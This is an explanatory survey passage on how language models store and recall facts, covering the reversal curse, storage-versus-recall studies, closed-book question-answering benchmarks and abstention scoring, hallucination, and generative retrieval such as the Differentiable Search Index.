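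A fair test of the reversal curse needs a reversed question that follows from the original fact, not just one with the names swapped. "Dante was born in Florence" does not imply that the person born in Florence is Dante, since many people were born there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse for a relation R and its proper inverse R⁻¹. After learning A R B, such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", a model should be able to complete B R⁻¹ A, "Bob is the child of Alice".

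Berglund and colleagues also found the asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the parent's famous child, it gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of those pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI has the training text and GPT-4's safety training may make it decline to discuss private individuals. Llama models without that kind of safety training showed the same pattern, though.

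More text alone is unlikely to fix the reversal curse. Most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so many will appear in only one order (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). The same paper reports that models did much better on reversed questions when trained on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters and raised its score on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit of models that predict the next token.

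Even after these fixes, a model may store a fact as two entries, one for each direction, whereas a database would need only one triple. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal vectors of models that had learned to answer in both directions and found patterns consistent with separate entries.

### Separating storage from recall

An ordinary accuracy score counts the same error whether the model never stored a fact or stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile to tell these cases apart in commercial models, whose parameters and training text are secret. It has ten test items for each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts.

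One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. The ten items are:

- Two encoding prompts. One gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and asks it to continue. The other gives the same passage but ends in a question.
- Four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a natural wording.
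- Multiple-choice versions of those four questions.

Each model answered every item eight times. If a model gives c correct and i incorrect replies to an item q, its grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

and it passes if g(q) is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one encoding prompt without thinking. It counts as known if the model passes all four questions, and the team tested this with and without thinking. The combinations give five profiles:

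| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

Calderon and colleagues graded more than 4 million replies from 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures became more common as the models stored more.

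The gap between storage and recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia articles and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed articles and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed. Kandpal and colleagues had treated poor performance on rare facts as a failure to learn them, which may have been right for the models of 2022. In the newest models, many of these facts seem to be stored but hard to recall.

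Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. In the multiple-choice versions, the gap disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

The multiple-choice result has another explanation. When a model has to choose which band Bobby Paterson formed from options that include Love and Money, it can check each option using the forward fact, from the band to its bassist. It can pass the test without a link from Paterson to the band, and the experiments on invented people suggest that such a link can be missing altogether.

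### Guesses and favourable facts

Part of the distance between encoded and known comes from the definitions. A model needs one success out of two to encode a fact and four out of four to know it. Suppose it passes each of the six items for 90% of the facts, independently of the others. It would encode

1 − 0.1² = 99%

of the facts and know only

0.9⁴ = 66%

even though it did equally well on every item. Real successes tend to go together, so the effect is smaller than this. The questions that ask for the object are a fairer comparison, and GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of its encoded facts there.

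A model might also complete the passage by guessing. The passages average 116 words, which is enough to narrow down a country, a period or a profession. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model select only blanks that a reader could not easily guess, and the answer never appears earlier in the passage. Bobby Paterson's name would be very hard to guess, but a year or a city is easier.

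They also point to the effect of thinking. In models designed to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The difference should be smaller if the encoding prompts mostly picked up guesses. But an easily guessed fact is also easier to work out by thinking, so some of the difference could arise without any storage. Hiding the subject's name in the passage, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT's templates, would show how often the remaining clues are enough to guess the fact.

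The results look better on Wikipedia facts than they would on most knowledge. Developers nearly always train on Wikipedia, and other websites copy it. Even the least-viewed articles in WikiProfile are better represented in training data than a notary listed in only one archive catalogue. The finding that storage is nearly complete therefore applies to encyclopedic facts, and is weak evidence about local records, small companies or private documents. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that it may not carry over to other sources.

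### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking helps with problems that have several steps, but recalling a bassist's name involves no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with such questions too, using Gemini 2.5 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can run with thinking on or off. They asked 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 generated from simple templates, and collected 100 answers to each question.

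Thinking raised the chance of a correct answer in one attempt and of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. In some cases the chance nearly doubled. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than single-fact questions.

One reason thinking helps a model recall facts is that it adds computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to look up a fact, but every token it generates before answering gives it another pass through them. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the others. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching thinking on. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the SimpleQA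 results worse.

Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% elsewhere in the same study. If those figures are comparable, filler accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. Filler was further behind ordinary thinking over many attempts, which suggests that the content of the thinking also matters.

The content of the model's thinking helps because related facts act as cues, an effect that Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking off. This recovered most of the improvement over many attempts, while a meaningless list of similar length did not. In effect, the model writes itself a passage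 like those in WikiProfile's encoding prompts.

The cues can be wrong. The researchers used web search to check the facts in each piece of the model's thinking. On the template questions, the model answered correctly 71.1% of the time when all of these facts were right, and 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Much of that gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

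Keeping only the attempts with correct intermediate facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, the selection used web search to check those facts, so the gain does not show what a model could achieve without outside help.

### Training a model to recall

Developers can train recall directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ma and Hewitt (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, 2026) rewarded OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA questions and let it think before answering. Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) did the same with several models but did not allow thinking. They also removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training, so the models could not raise their scores by learning the answers there. The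 table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Test | GPT-OSS-20B, with thinking | Llama 3.1 8B, without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 → 70.0 | 63.5 → 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 → 34.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 → 4.1 | 5.4 → 4.7 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the teams marked answers differently and GPT-OSS-20B trained only on TriviaQA.

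Ma and Hewitt found that training did not clearly improve the quality of the model's thinking. The thinking grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, but the trained model often reached the right answer sooner instead of reasoning in more depth. This fits the evidence from filler text, since the text that helps a model recall a fact doesn't have to resemble an argument.

Yang and colleagues found signs that training mainly made existing answers easier to reach. They drew 128 answers to each question from the untrained models. When the model's most probable answer was wrong but 9 to 16 of the samples were right, training fixed the answer in about half of the cases. When none of the samples was right, it still fixed 6% to 13% of the answers. The untrained models could also reach most of the answers that became available after training within 256 attempts.

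The most useful training questions were those the model had answered incorrectly in all 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced, on average, 83% of the improvement gained from training on all of it. A correct answer occasionally appeared during training, and the reward then made it more likely.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model already produces some of the time. On SimpleQA, correct answers are so rare that neither form of training helped much. The model may need new study material to learn those facts, as in Active Reading.

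### Recognising an answer without producing it

Some answers almost never appear, even when a model is asked the same question many times. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for evidence of these answers in the internal vectors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each.

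One way to measure a model's knowledge of a question is the score K, the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. One external scoring method uses the probability that the model will generate the answer. Another asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability of "True". The internal method uses a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that reads the model's vectors for the question and answer together.

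Google's Gemma 2 9B shows the difference on the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs:

| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
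| Internal classifier | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Across the three models, the internal classifier's average K was 40% higher than that of the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B, so the amount of knowledge that models store but don't express varies greatly. For about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

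This shows that the vectors contain information that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that the model could recall the answer, because recognising a name is easier than producing it. The ranking also covers only the wrong answers that the model generated. If these are poor guesses, the correct answer may stand out even if the model does not hold the exact fact.

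Gekhman and colleagues used the classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers. Accuracy rose from 21.2%, when the model gave its most probable answer, to 23.7%. When they also added the correct answer to any list that lacked it, accuracy reached 32.0%. A model working alone cannot gain those last eight points this way, because the classifier can choose only from answers the model has produced.

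## Answering questions without documents

Closed-book question answering means answering from parametric knowledge, without documents or tools. The name comes from exams taken without books. An open-book system can search an external store first. In LAMA, a model fills in one missing word in a template, whereas a closed-book test requires it to write the whole answer to a question that someone typed into a search engine or wrote for a quiz.

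The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. A model can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", so newer tests report a further score:

accuracy over attempted questions = correct / (correct + wrong)

A model that attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 right has an accuracy of 30% over all questions and 75% over those it attempted. The 75% matters more to someone relying on a single answer, while the 30% matters more to someone who needs the system to handle most questions.

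### T5 without the documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named this task "closed-book question answering" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They took T5, a family of Google models trained to restore missing stretches of web text, and trained it further on questions paired with answers. The questions came from Natural Questions (Google searches), WebQuestions (other web searches) and TriviaQA (quiz questions). Each collection also supplies documents or database entries that contain the answers, but T5 received only the questions as input.

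A reply counted as correct only if it matched a listed answer exactly, apart from differences in capitalization, punctuation, spacing and articles. The table gives accuracy in percent. Dense Passage Retrieval, the strongest search-and-read system in the comparison, looks for answers in Wikipedia.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
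| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Dense Passage Retrieval | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Making the model 50 times larger added 6.7 points on Natural Questions and 18.5 on TriviaQA. Training it further to restore names and dates hidden in Wikipedia sentences added another 8.7 points on TriviaQA, with no new parameters.

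Exact matching understated the model's accuracy. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 replies to Natural Questions that had been marked wrong automatically, only 62% were actually wrong. In 20 cases the wording differed from the listed answer, as with "April 15th" for "April 15". In another 20 the reply was right but missing from the list, and 17 questions, such as who the Northern Ireland secretary is, had no fixed answer. Correcting for these cases raised the model's score to 57.8%. That figure is not comparable with the 41.5% for Dense Passage Retrieval, which searches documents for answers and would also gain from the correction, though probably by less.

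### Questions the models had already seen

Many of the test questions behind these scores overlapped with the training data. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared the test and training questions in the same three collections. Depending on the collection, 58% to 72% of the test answers also appeared as training answers. They also checked 1,000 test questions from each collection by hand and found that 28% to 34% had a paraphrase among the training questions. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matched the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

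They split the Natural Questions test accordingly and scored several systems on each part. BART is a smaller closed-book model, and Fusion-in-Decoder reads 100 retrieved passages before it answers. The "closest question" program finds the most similar training question and returns its answer, without using a language model to write one.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question and answer |
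|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Closest question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

Repeated questions made up about a third of the test and accounted for about two thirds of T5's correct answers. T5 even beat Fusion-in-Decoder on them, but did far worse than it when both the question and the answer were new. Overall, BART did no better than the program that copies answers.

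The 9.4% probably underestimates what T5 had learned from web text. Common answers, such as countries, small numbers and famous people, tend to appear in the training set, so the questions with new answers are about rarer things. T5 might also have answered some of the repeated questions without having seen them in training. Still, Lewis and colleagues showed that a single accuracy figure on these tests mixes facts from the web with answers from the practice questions. They found no exact duplicates, so a search for identical questions would have missed the problem.

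### SimpleQA and the option to abstain

By 2024, the older collections had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question has one answer that should not change over time, and two people had to reach it independently. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. SimpleQA scores therefore measure performance on questions chosen to be hard for earlier models.

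A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the correct answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and did not attempt 35.0%, so its accuracy on attempted questions was 44.5%. GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong and did not attempt about 1%.

The F-score combines accuracy with accuracy over attempted questions. For c correct answers out of a attempts on n questions, it simplifies to

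F = 2c / (n + a)

On this measure the two models are close, at 35.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38.4% for GPT-4o. However, the F-score still rewards guessing. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its probability of being right is greater than c/(n + a), which is half of F. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues point out that a penalty for wrong answers avoids this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, which none of the eight models they tested did.

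In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) revised the test. The original had some wrong answers in its key and too many questions about dates and names, including 119 on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut it to 1,000 questions, favouring those that leading models got wrong, and accepted numerical answers within a set range. The table shows three of their results from September 2025, in percent. Its last two columns give the scores after the penalties, in points per 100 questions.

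| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Points, penalty 1 | Points, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | +12 | −337 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | +7 | −342 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | +3 | −128 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks last of the three models on the F-score and first with a penalty of 9, although with that penalty a program that always abstained would score zero and beat all three. The models were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, at 54% to 56%, and differed mainly in how often they attempted an answer. They were not told about a penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

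Models scored nearly 100% on the same questions when they could use search and other tools. The facts are therefore easy to find, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 44% of the answers wrong because it was working without documents.

### Memory and search scored separately

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) tests these abilities with separate sets of questions. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions, chosen to reflect what many users ask about. Wikipedia had to contain each answer, so that every model had probably seen it in training. The team removed any question that at least one of five open models could answer. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which combine several facts, and every model uses the same search engine.

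The table gives results in percent. The "wrong" columns show what remains after subtracting correct replies and abstentions, so they may include a few replies the grader could not classify.

| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: abstained | Closed-book: wrong | Search: correct | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 77.7 | 13.2 |
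| GPT-5.1 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 45.5 | 62.4 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.8 | 69.8 | 8.0 |

When these models failed to give a correct closed-book answer, they usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. Wrong answers made up 94% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, 80% of GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.5's, 70% of GPT-5's and 56% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The smaller GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of all questions and answered 16.4% wrongly.

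The two parts use different questions, so the gap between their scores does not measure how much search helps. The ranking may slightly favour Google's models, because Google built the test and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the closed-book replies. Cheng and colleagues found the same ranking with a panel of graders from three companies.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a closed-book test of 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. In August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both accounts for 50.4% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol for 45.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 for 44.2%. The models gave only one account for about half of the questions, and failed on 2.2%, 2.8% and 5.4% respectively.

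Those low failure rates may understate how common closed-book errors are. A question with two acceptable answers is easier to get partly right. Pan and colleagues also kept only facts they could confirm in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia, so their questions are less obscure than the material on the poor-quality web pages they started from.

### With and without the right passage

Gu and colleagues, whose small models have entirely public training text, also measured how much a passage adds to what a model remembers. For each question in Natural Questions and SQuAD, they searched the 97 million web documents in that text for the answer, then used a language model to discard chance matches. The remaining documents contained answers to 66.2% of the Natural Questions and 70.9% of the SQuAD questions.

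They then asked those questions with and without a passage of about 200 words from the training text that contained the answer. For SQuAD, they also tried the passage the question's author had used. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over the versions of each model size.

| Parameters | Natural Questions: no passage | Natural Questions: training passage | SQuAD: no passage | SQuAD: training passage | SQuAD: author's passage |
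|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 1.9 billion | 19.7 | 49.2 | 11.8 | 47.4 | 67.9 |
| 2.2 billion | 24.6 | 49.5 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 70.4 |

Closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions was about 5 points higher with 2.2 billion parameters than with 1.9 billion, while accuracy with the passage was nearly the same. The larger model stored more answers, but giving it the passage still doubled its score. These results cover a narrow range of sizes, and models this small read poorly, missing about half of the answers even when the passage contained them.

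Models' training still mattered when they were given a passage. When given the passage each question was written from, a 2.2-billion-parameter model answered 72.1% of the SQuAD questions that its training text covered and 61.0% of the others. Some of this gap may arise because the uncovered questions are harder.

The passages in this experiment always contained the answer, but a real search engine often returns pages that don't. On Natural Questions, a 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 19.8% with no passage and 15.2% with only an irrelevant passage. Adding irrelevant passages to the right one also lowered accuracy. When the right passage came first and the question last, accuracy as judged by another model fell from 49.2% with no irrelevant passages to 44.7% with one and 37.8% with four.

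### Why models guess

Wrong answers would do less harm if models abstained when they lacked a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such guesses to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not memorised. Training still rewards it for continuing "was born on" as its training text does, which is with a date. For facts like these, the researchers prove that, with at least 99% probability,

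error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a model is trained on 100 million examples, 20% of them have a question that appears only once, and each question has 364 possible wrong dates, the model's error rate is at least 18% minus δ. Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at one threshold, and ordinary training tends to make it small. The number of facts that appear only once matters because it indicates how many other facts the training text lacks entirely, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

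The formula applies to a model that has only learned to predict text, and it doesn't imply that errors are inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make none, but its δ would be large because it would no longer match its training text. Later training can make a model abstain more often, for example by rewarding it for doing so.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this later training often does the opposite, because developers want high scores on well-known tests. Under ordinary marking, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which always earns zero. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right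 is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 90% the penalty is 9, the same as in the SimpleQA example. Stating the threshold in the question tells every model how cautious to be.

The argument about marking is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much guessing marking causes. In the FACTS results, models from developers who compete on the same public tests abstain at very different rates, so marking alone does not determine how often a model guesses.

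### Can a model tell when it lacks a fact?

Better marking helps only if something inside the model distinguishes facts it holds from facts it lacks. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues found some sign of this. Models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy, although it was consistently too high. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two were roughly equal, so a most common answer that appeared in about 70% of attempts was right about 70% of the time.

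Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, found no useful signal in Pythia-12B, an older open model, of whether its training text contained the answer to a question. They searched that text for documents that answer each TriviaQA question, which gave 10,672 answerable and 594 unanswerable test questions. Pythia rarely declined the unanswerable ones, even when told to reply "I don't know" if unsure, and it gave its replies nearly the same probabilities in both groups.

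This result has an alternative explanation. A fact can appear in the training text without the model storing or recalling it, so Pythia probably could not answer many of the "answerable" questions either, which would make the two groups look alike. The same study found that the training text contained the answers to 94.7% of the questions that an earlier method had labelled unanswerable because the model did not get them right every time.

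Further training on when to abstain raised Pythia's F-score only from 30.8% to about 40%. In this study, the F-score also counts answers to unanswerable questions as errors. Kusuma and colleagues raised the score to 58.6% by letting the model search its own training text, so the system was no longer answering from memory. A trained classifier checks whether any of ten retrieved documents answers the question, and the system replies "I don't know" if none does.

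Models that abstain more also tend to decline questions they could have answered. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which includes questions about concepts that don't exist, models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. Six models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a nonexistent concept means, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

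Recent commercial models can abstain often. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested several models on 1,800 four-option multiple-choice questions about financial events from January to September 2026. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose an option, it got 41.7% right. When it could also reply "I don't know", it did so 87.4% of the time and got 75.6% of its remaining answers right. Wrong answers fell from 58.3% of all replies to about 3%, but overall accuracy also fell to 9.5%, so a test that counts only correct answers would score the model far lower when it can abstain. Questions about 2026 may be unusually easy to decline because the date suggests that the answer is newer than the training data, whereas a question about a fourteenth-century notary has no such cue.

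## Replacing retrieval with generation

A closed-book model can answer a question correctly but give the reader no way to check the answer. Metzler and colleagues made this one of their main complaints about the language models of 2021, which they called "dilettantes". These models learn statements such as "The sky is blue" from their training text, but not which documents contain them, so they can't cite a document to support what they write.

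Their remedy, model-based information retrieval, uses a single model that links words to documents as well as to other words. Training this model on a collection would replace building an index, and running it would replace retrieval and ranking. A user could enter a question and get an answer or the identifiers of relevant documents, or enter an identifier and get a summary of that document.

Metzler and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns pages and leaves the reader to combine them, while an ordinary language model writes a fluent answer with no sources. The proposed system would write the answer and cite documents to support its claims. Developers could train one model to write and cite together, or add a citing step to an existing language model. Metzler and colleagues thought the added step would be easier,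 but warned that the citations might not fit the text because separate processes would produce them.

Researchers have since developed narrower methods. In generative retrieval, a model outputs document identifiers instead of an answer. In generate-then-read and related methods, a model writes a passage from memory and uses it in place of one retrieved by a search engine.

### A search index inside the parameters

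Tay, Tran and colleagues (2022), a Google team that included Metzler, built a generative retriever called the Differentiable Search Index (DSI), described in *Transformer Memory as a Differentiable Search Index*. They trained T5 models on two tasks. In the indexing task, the model receives the opening words of a document and must output its identifier. In the retrieval task, it receives a question and must output the identifier of the document that answers it.

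Suppose a collection has three documents:

| Document | Identifier | Indexing example | Retrieval example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of Dante | 11 | "Dante Alighieri was an Italian poet" → 11 | "who wrote the Divine Comedy" → 11 |
| Biography of Petrarch | 12 | "Petrarch was a scholar and poet" → 12 | "who wrote sonnets to Laura" → 12 |
| Article on the Arno | 21 | "The Arno is a river in Tuscany" → 21 | "what river runs through Florence" → 21 |

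The first digit stands for a topic, with 1 for poets and 2 for rivers. After training, a user asks "Where was Dante born?", which was not among the examples. The model outputs an identifier one digit at a time. It might give 1 a probability of 0.90 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.06. After a 1, it might give 1 a probability of 0.80 and 2 a probability of 0.15, and after a 2, it might give 1 a probability of 0.70. The documents then score

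- Dante: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72
- Petrarch: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135
- Arno: 0.06 × 0.70 = 0.042

This gives a ranked list, as a search engine would. The reader, or another program, still has to open Dante's biography to find "Florence".

The remaining probability goes to identifiers that belong to no document, such as 13 or 22. Constrained decoding rules these out by storing the valid identifiers as a tree and letting the model choose only digits that continue one of them. After a first digit of 2, for example, the model can choose only 1. A large collection has too many identifiers to score every one, so the system uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial identifiers at each step.

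Tay and colleagues did not constrain the output. Pradeep, Hui and colleagues (2023) later found in *How Does Generative Retrieval Scale to Millions of Passages?* that fewer than 1 in 20 candidates from DSI-type models were invalid, and that constrained decoding improved results only slightly.

Tay and colleagues compared three kinds of identifier:

- An atomic identifier is a new token that stands for one document. The model can output it in a single step, but each document adds a vector to the parameters.
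- A naive string is an arbitrary number, such as 42915, that the model writes in pieces. The digits have no meaning.
- A semantic identifier works like those in the example. Software sorts the documents into ten groups by similarity and keeps splitting any group with more than 100 documents. The digits record the path to each document.

They tested the models on Natural Questions, where the task was to find, among about 228,000 documents, the Wikipedia article that answers a question. The baselines were BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and vector search with T5 models. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right article came first or in the top ten.

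| System | Parameters | First | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 11.6 | 34.4 |
| Vector search | 220 million | 20.5 | 58.3 |
| Vector search | 11 billion | 24.3 | 67.3 |
| DSI, semantic identifiers | 250 million | 27.4 | 56.6 |
| DSI, semantic identifiers | 11 billion | 40.4 | 70.3 |
| DSI, naive strings | 11 billion | 23.8 | 55.9 |
| DSI, atomic identifiers | 11 billion | 24.0 | 55.1 |

DSI with semantic identifiers ranked the right article first much more often than vector search did, but the two placed it in the top ten at similar rates. Larger models helped DSI far more than they helped vector search.

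Without the indexing task, a model trained on a smaller set of articles never ranked the right one first. The direction of training mattered too, much as in the reversal curse. A model trained to produce a document's text from its identifier also scored zero, because retrieval requires the identifier as the output.

DSI learns a shallow index. The main experiments used only the first 32 tokens of each article, and results fell substantially when the researchers used more than 64. So little text was probably enough because a Wikipedia article usually opens with a summary of its subject. A fact in the twentieth paragraph of a long report would be much harder to find this way, unless a training question covered it.

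### From thousands of documents to millions

Pradeep and colleagues tested DSI on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million short passages with questions from web searches. They measured results by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, with 0 for anything below tenth place. The table gives the average score times 100. The DSI models are small versions of T5 with 220 million parameters, not counting any added for atomic identifiers.

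| System | 100,000 passages | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 18.4 |
| BM25 with generated questions | 80.4 | 56.6 | 27.2 |
| Vector search | 83.2 | 60.7 | 34.8 |
| DSI, original training, naive strings | 23.9 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| DSI, generated questions, naive strings | 78.7 | 55.4 | 13.3 |
| DSI, generated questions, atomic identifiers | 80.3 | 55.8 | 24.2 |

The original training method did badly largely because most passages had no questions. Only 5.8% of the 8.8 million passages had one in the training set, so the model saw the rest only in the indexing task. Pradeep and colleagues therefore had another model write 40 questions for each passage. Training DSI on these questions alone worked better than training it on both the questions and the passages' own text. Adding the questions to the passages also improved BM25's search results.

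At full size, atomic identifiers seem far better than naive strings, but they also add a vector of 768 numbers for each passage:

8.8 million × 768 ≈ 6.8 billion parameters

When the researchers instead used larger T5 models with naive strings, the score rose to 21.4 at 783 million parameters and 26.7 at 2.8 billion, then fell to 24.3 at 11 billion. The best generative retriever scored well below vector search and slightly below BM25 with generated questions.

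Lack of storage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Choosing one of 8.8 million passages takes about 23 bits, so the identifiers contain about 203 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model with 2.8 billion parameters could hold 27 times as much. This calculation leaves out what the model must learn about each passage to recognise questions about it. But if space were the main problem, the 11-billion-parameter model should have done better.

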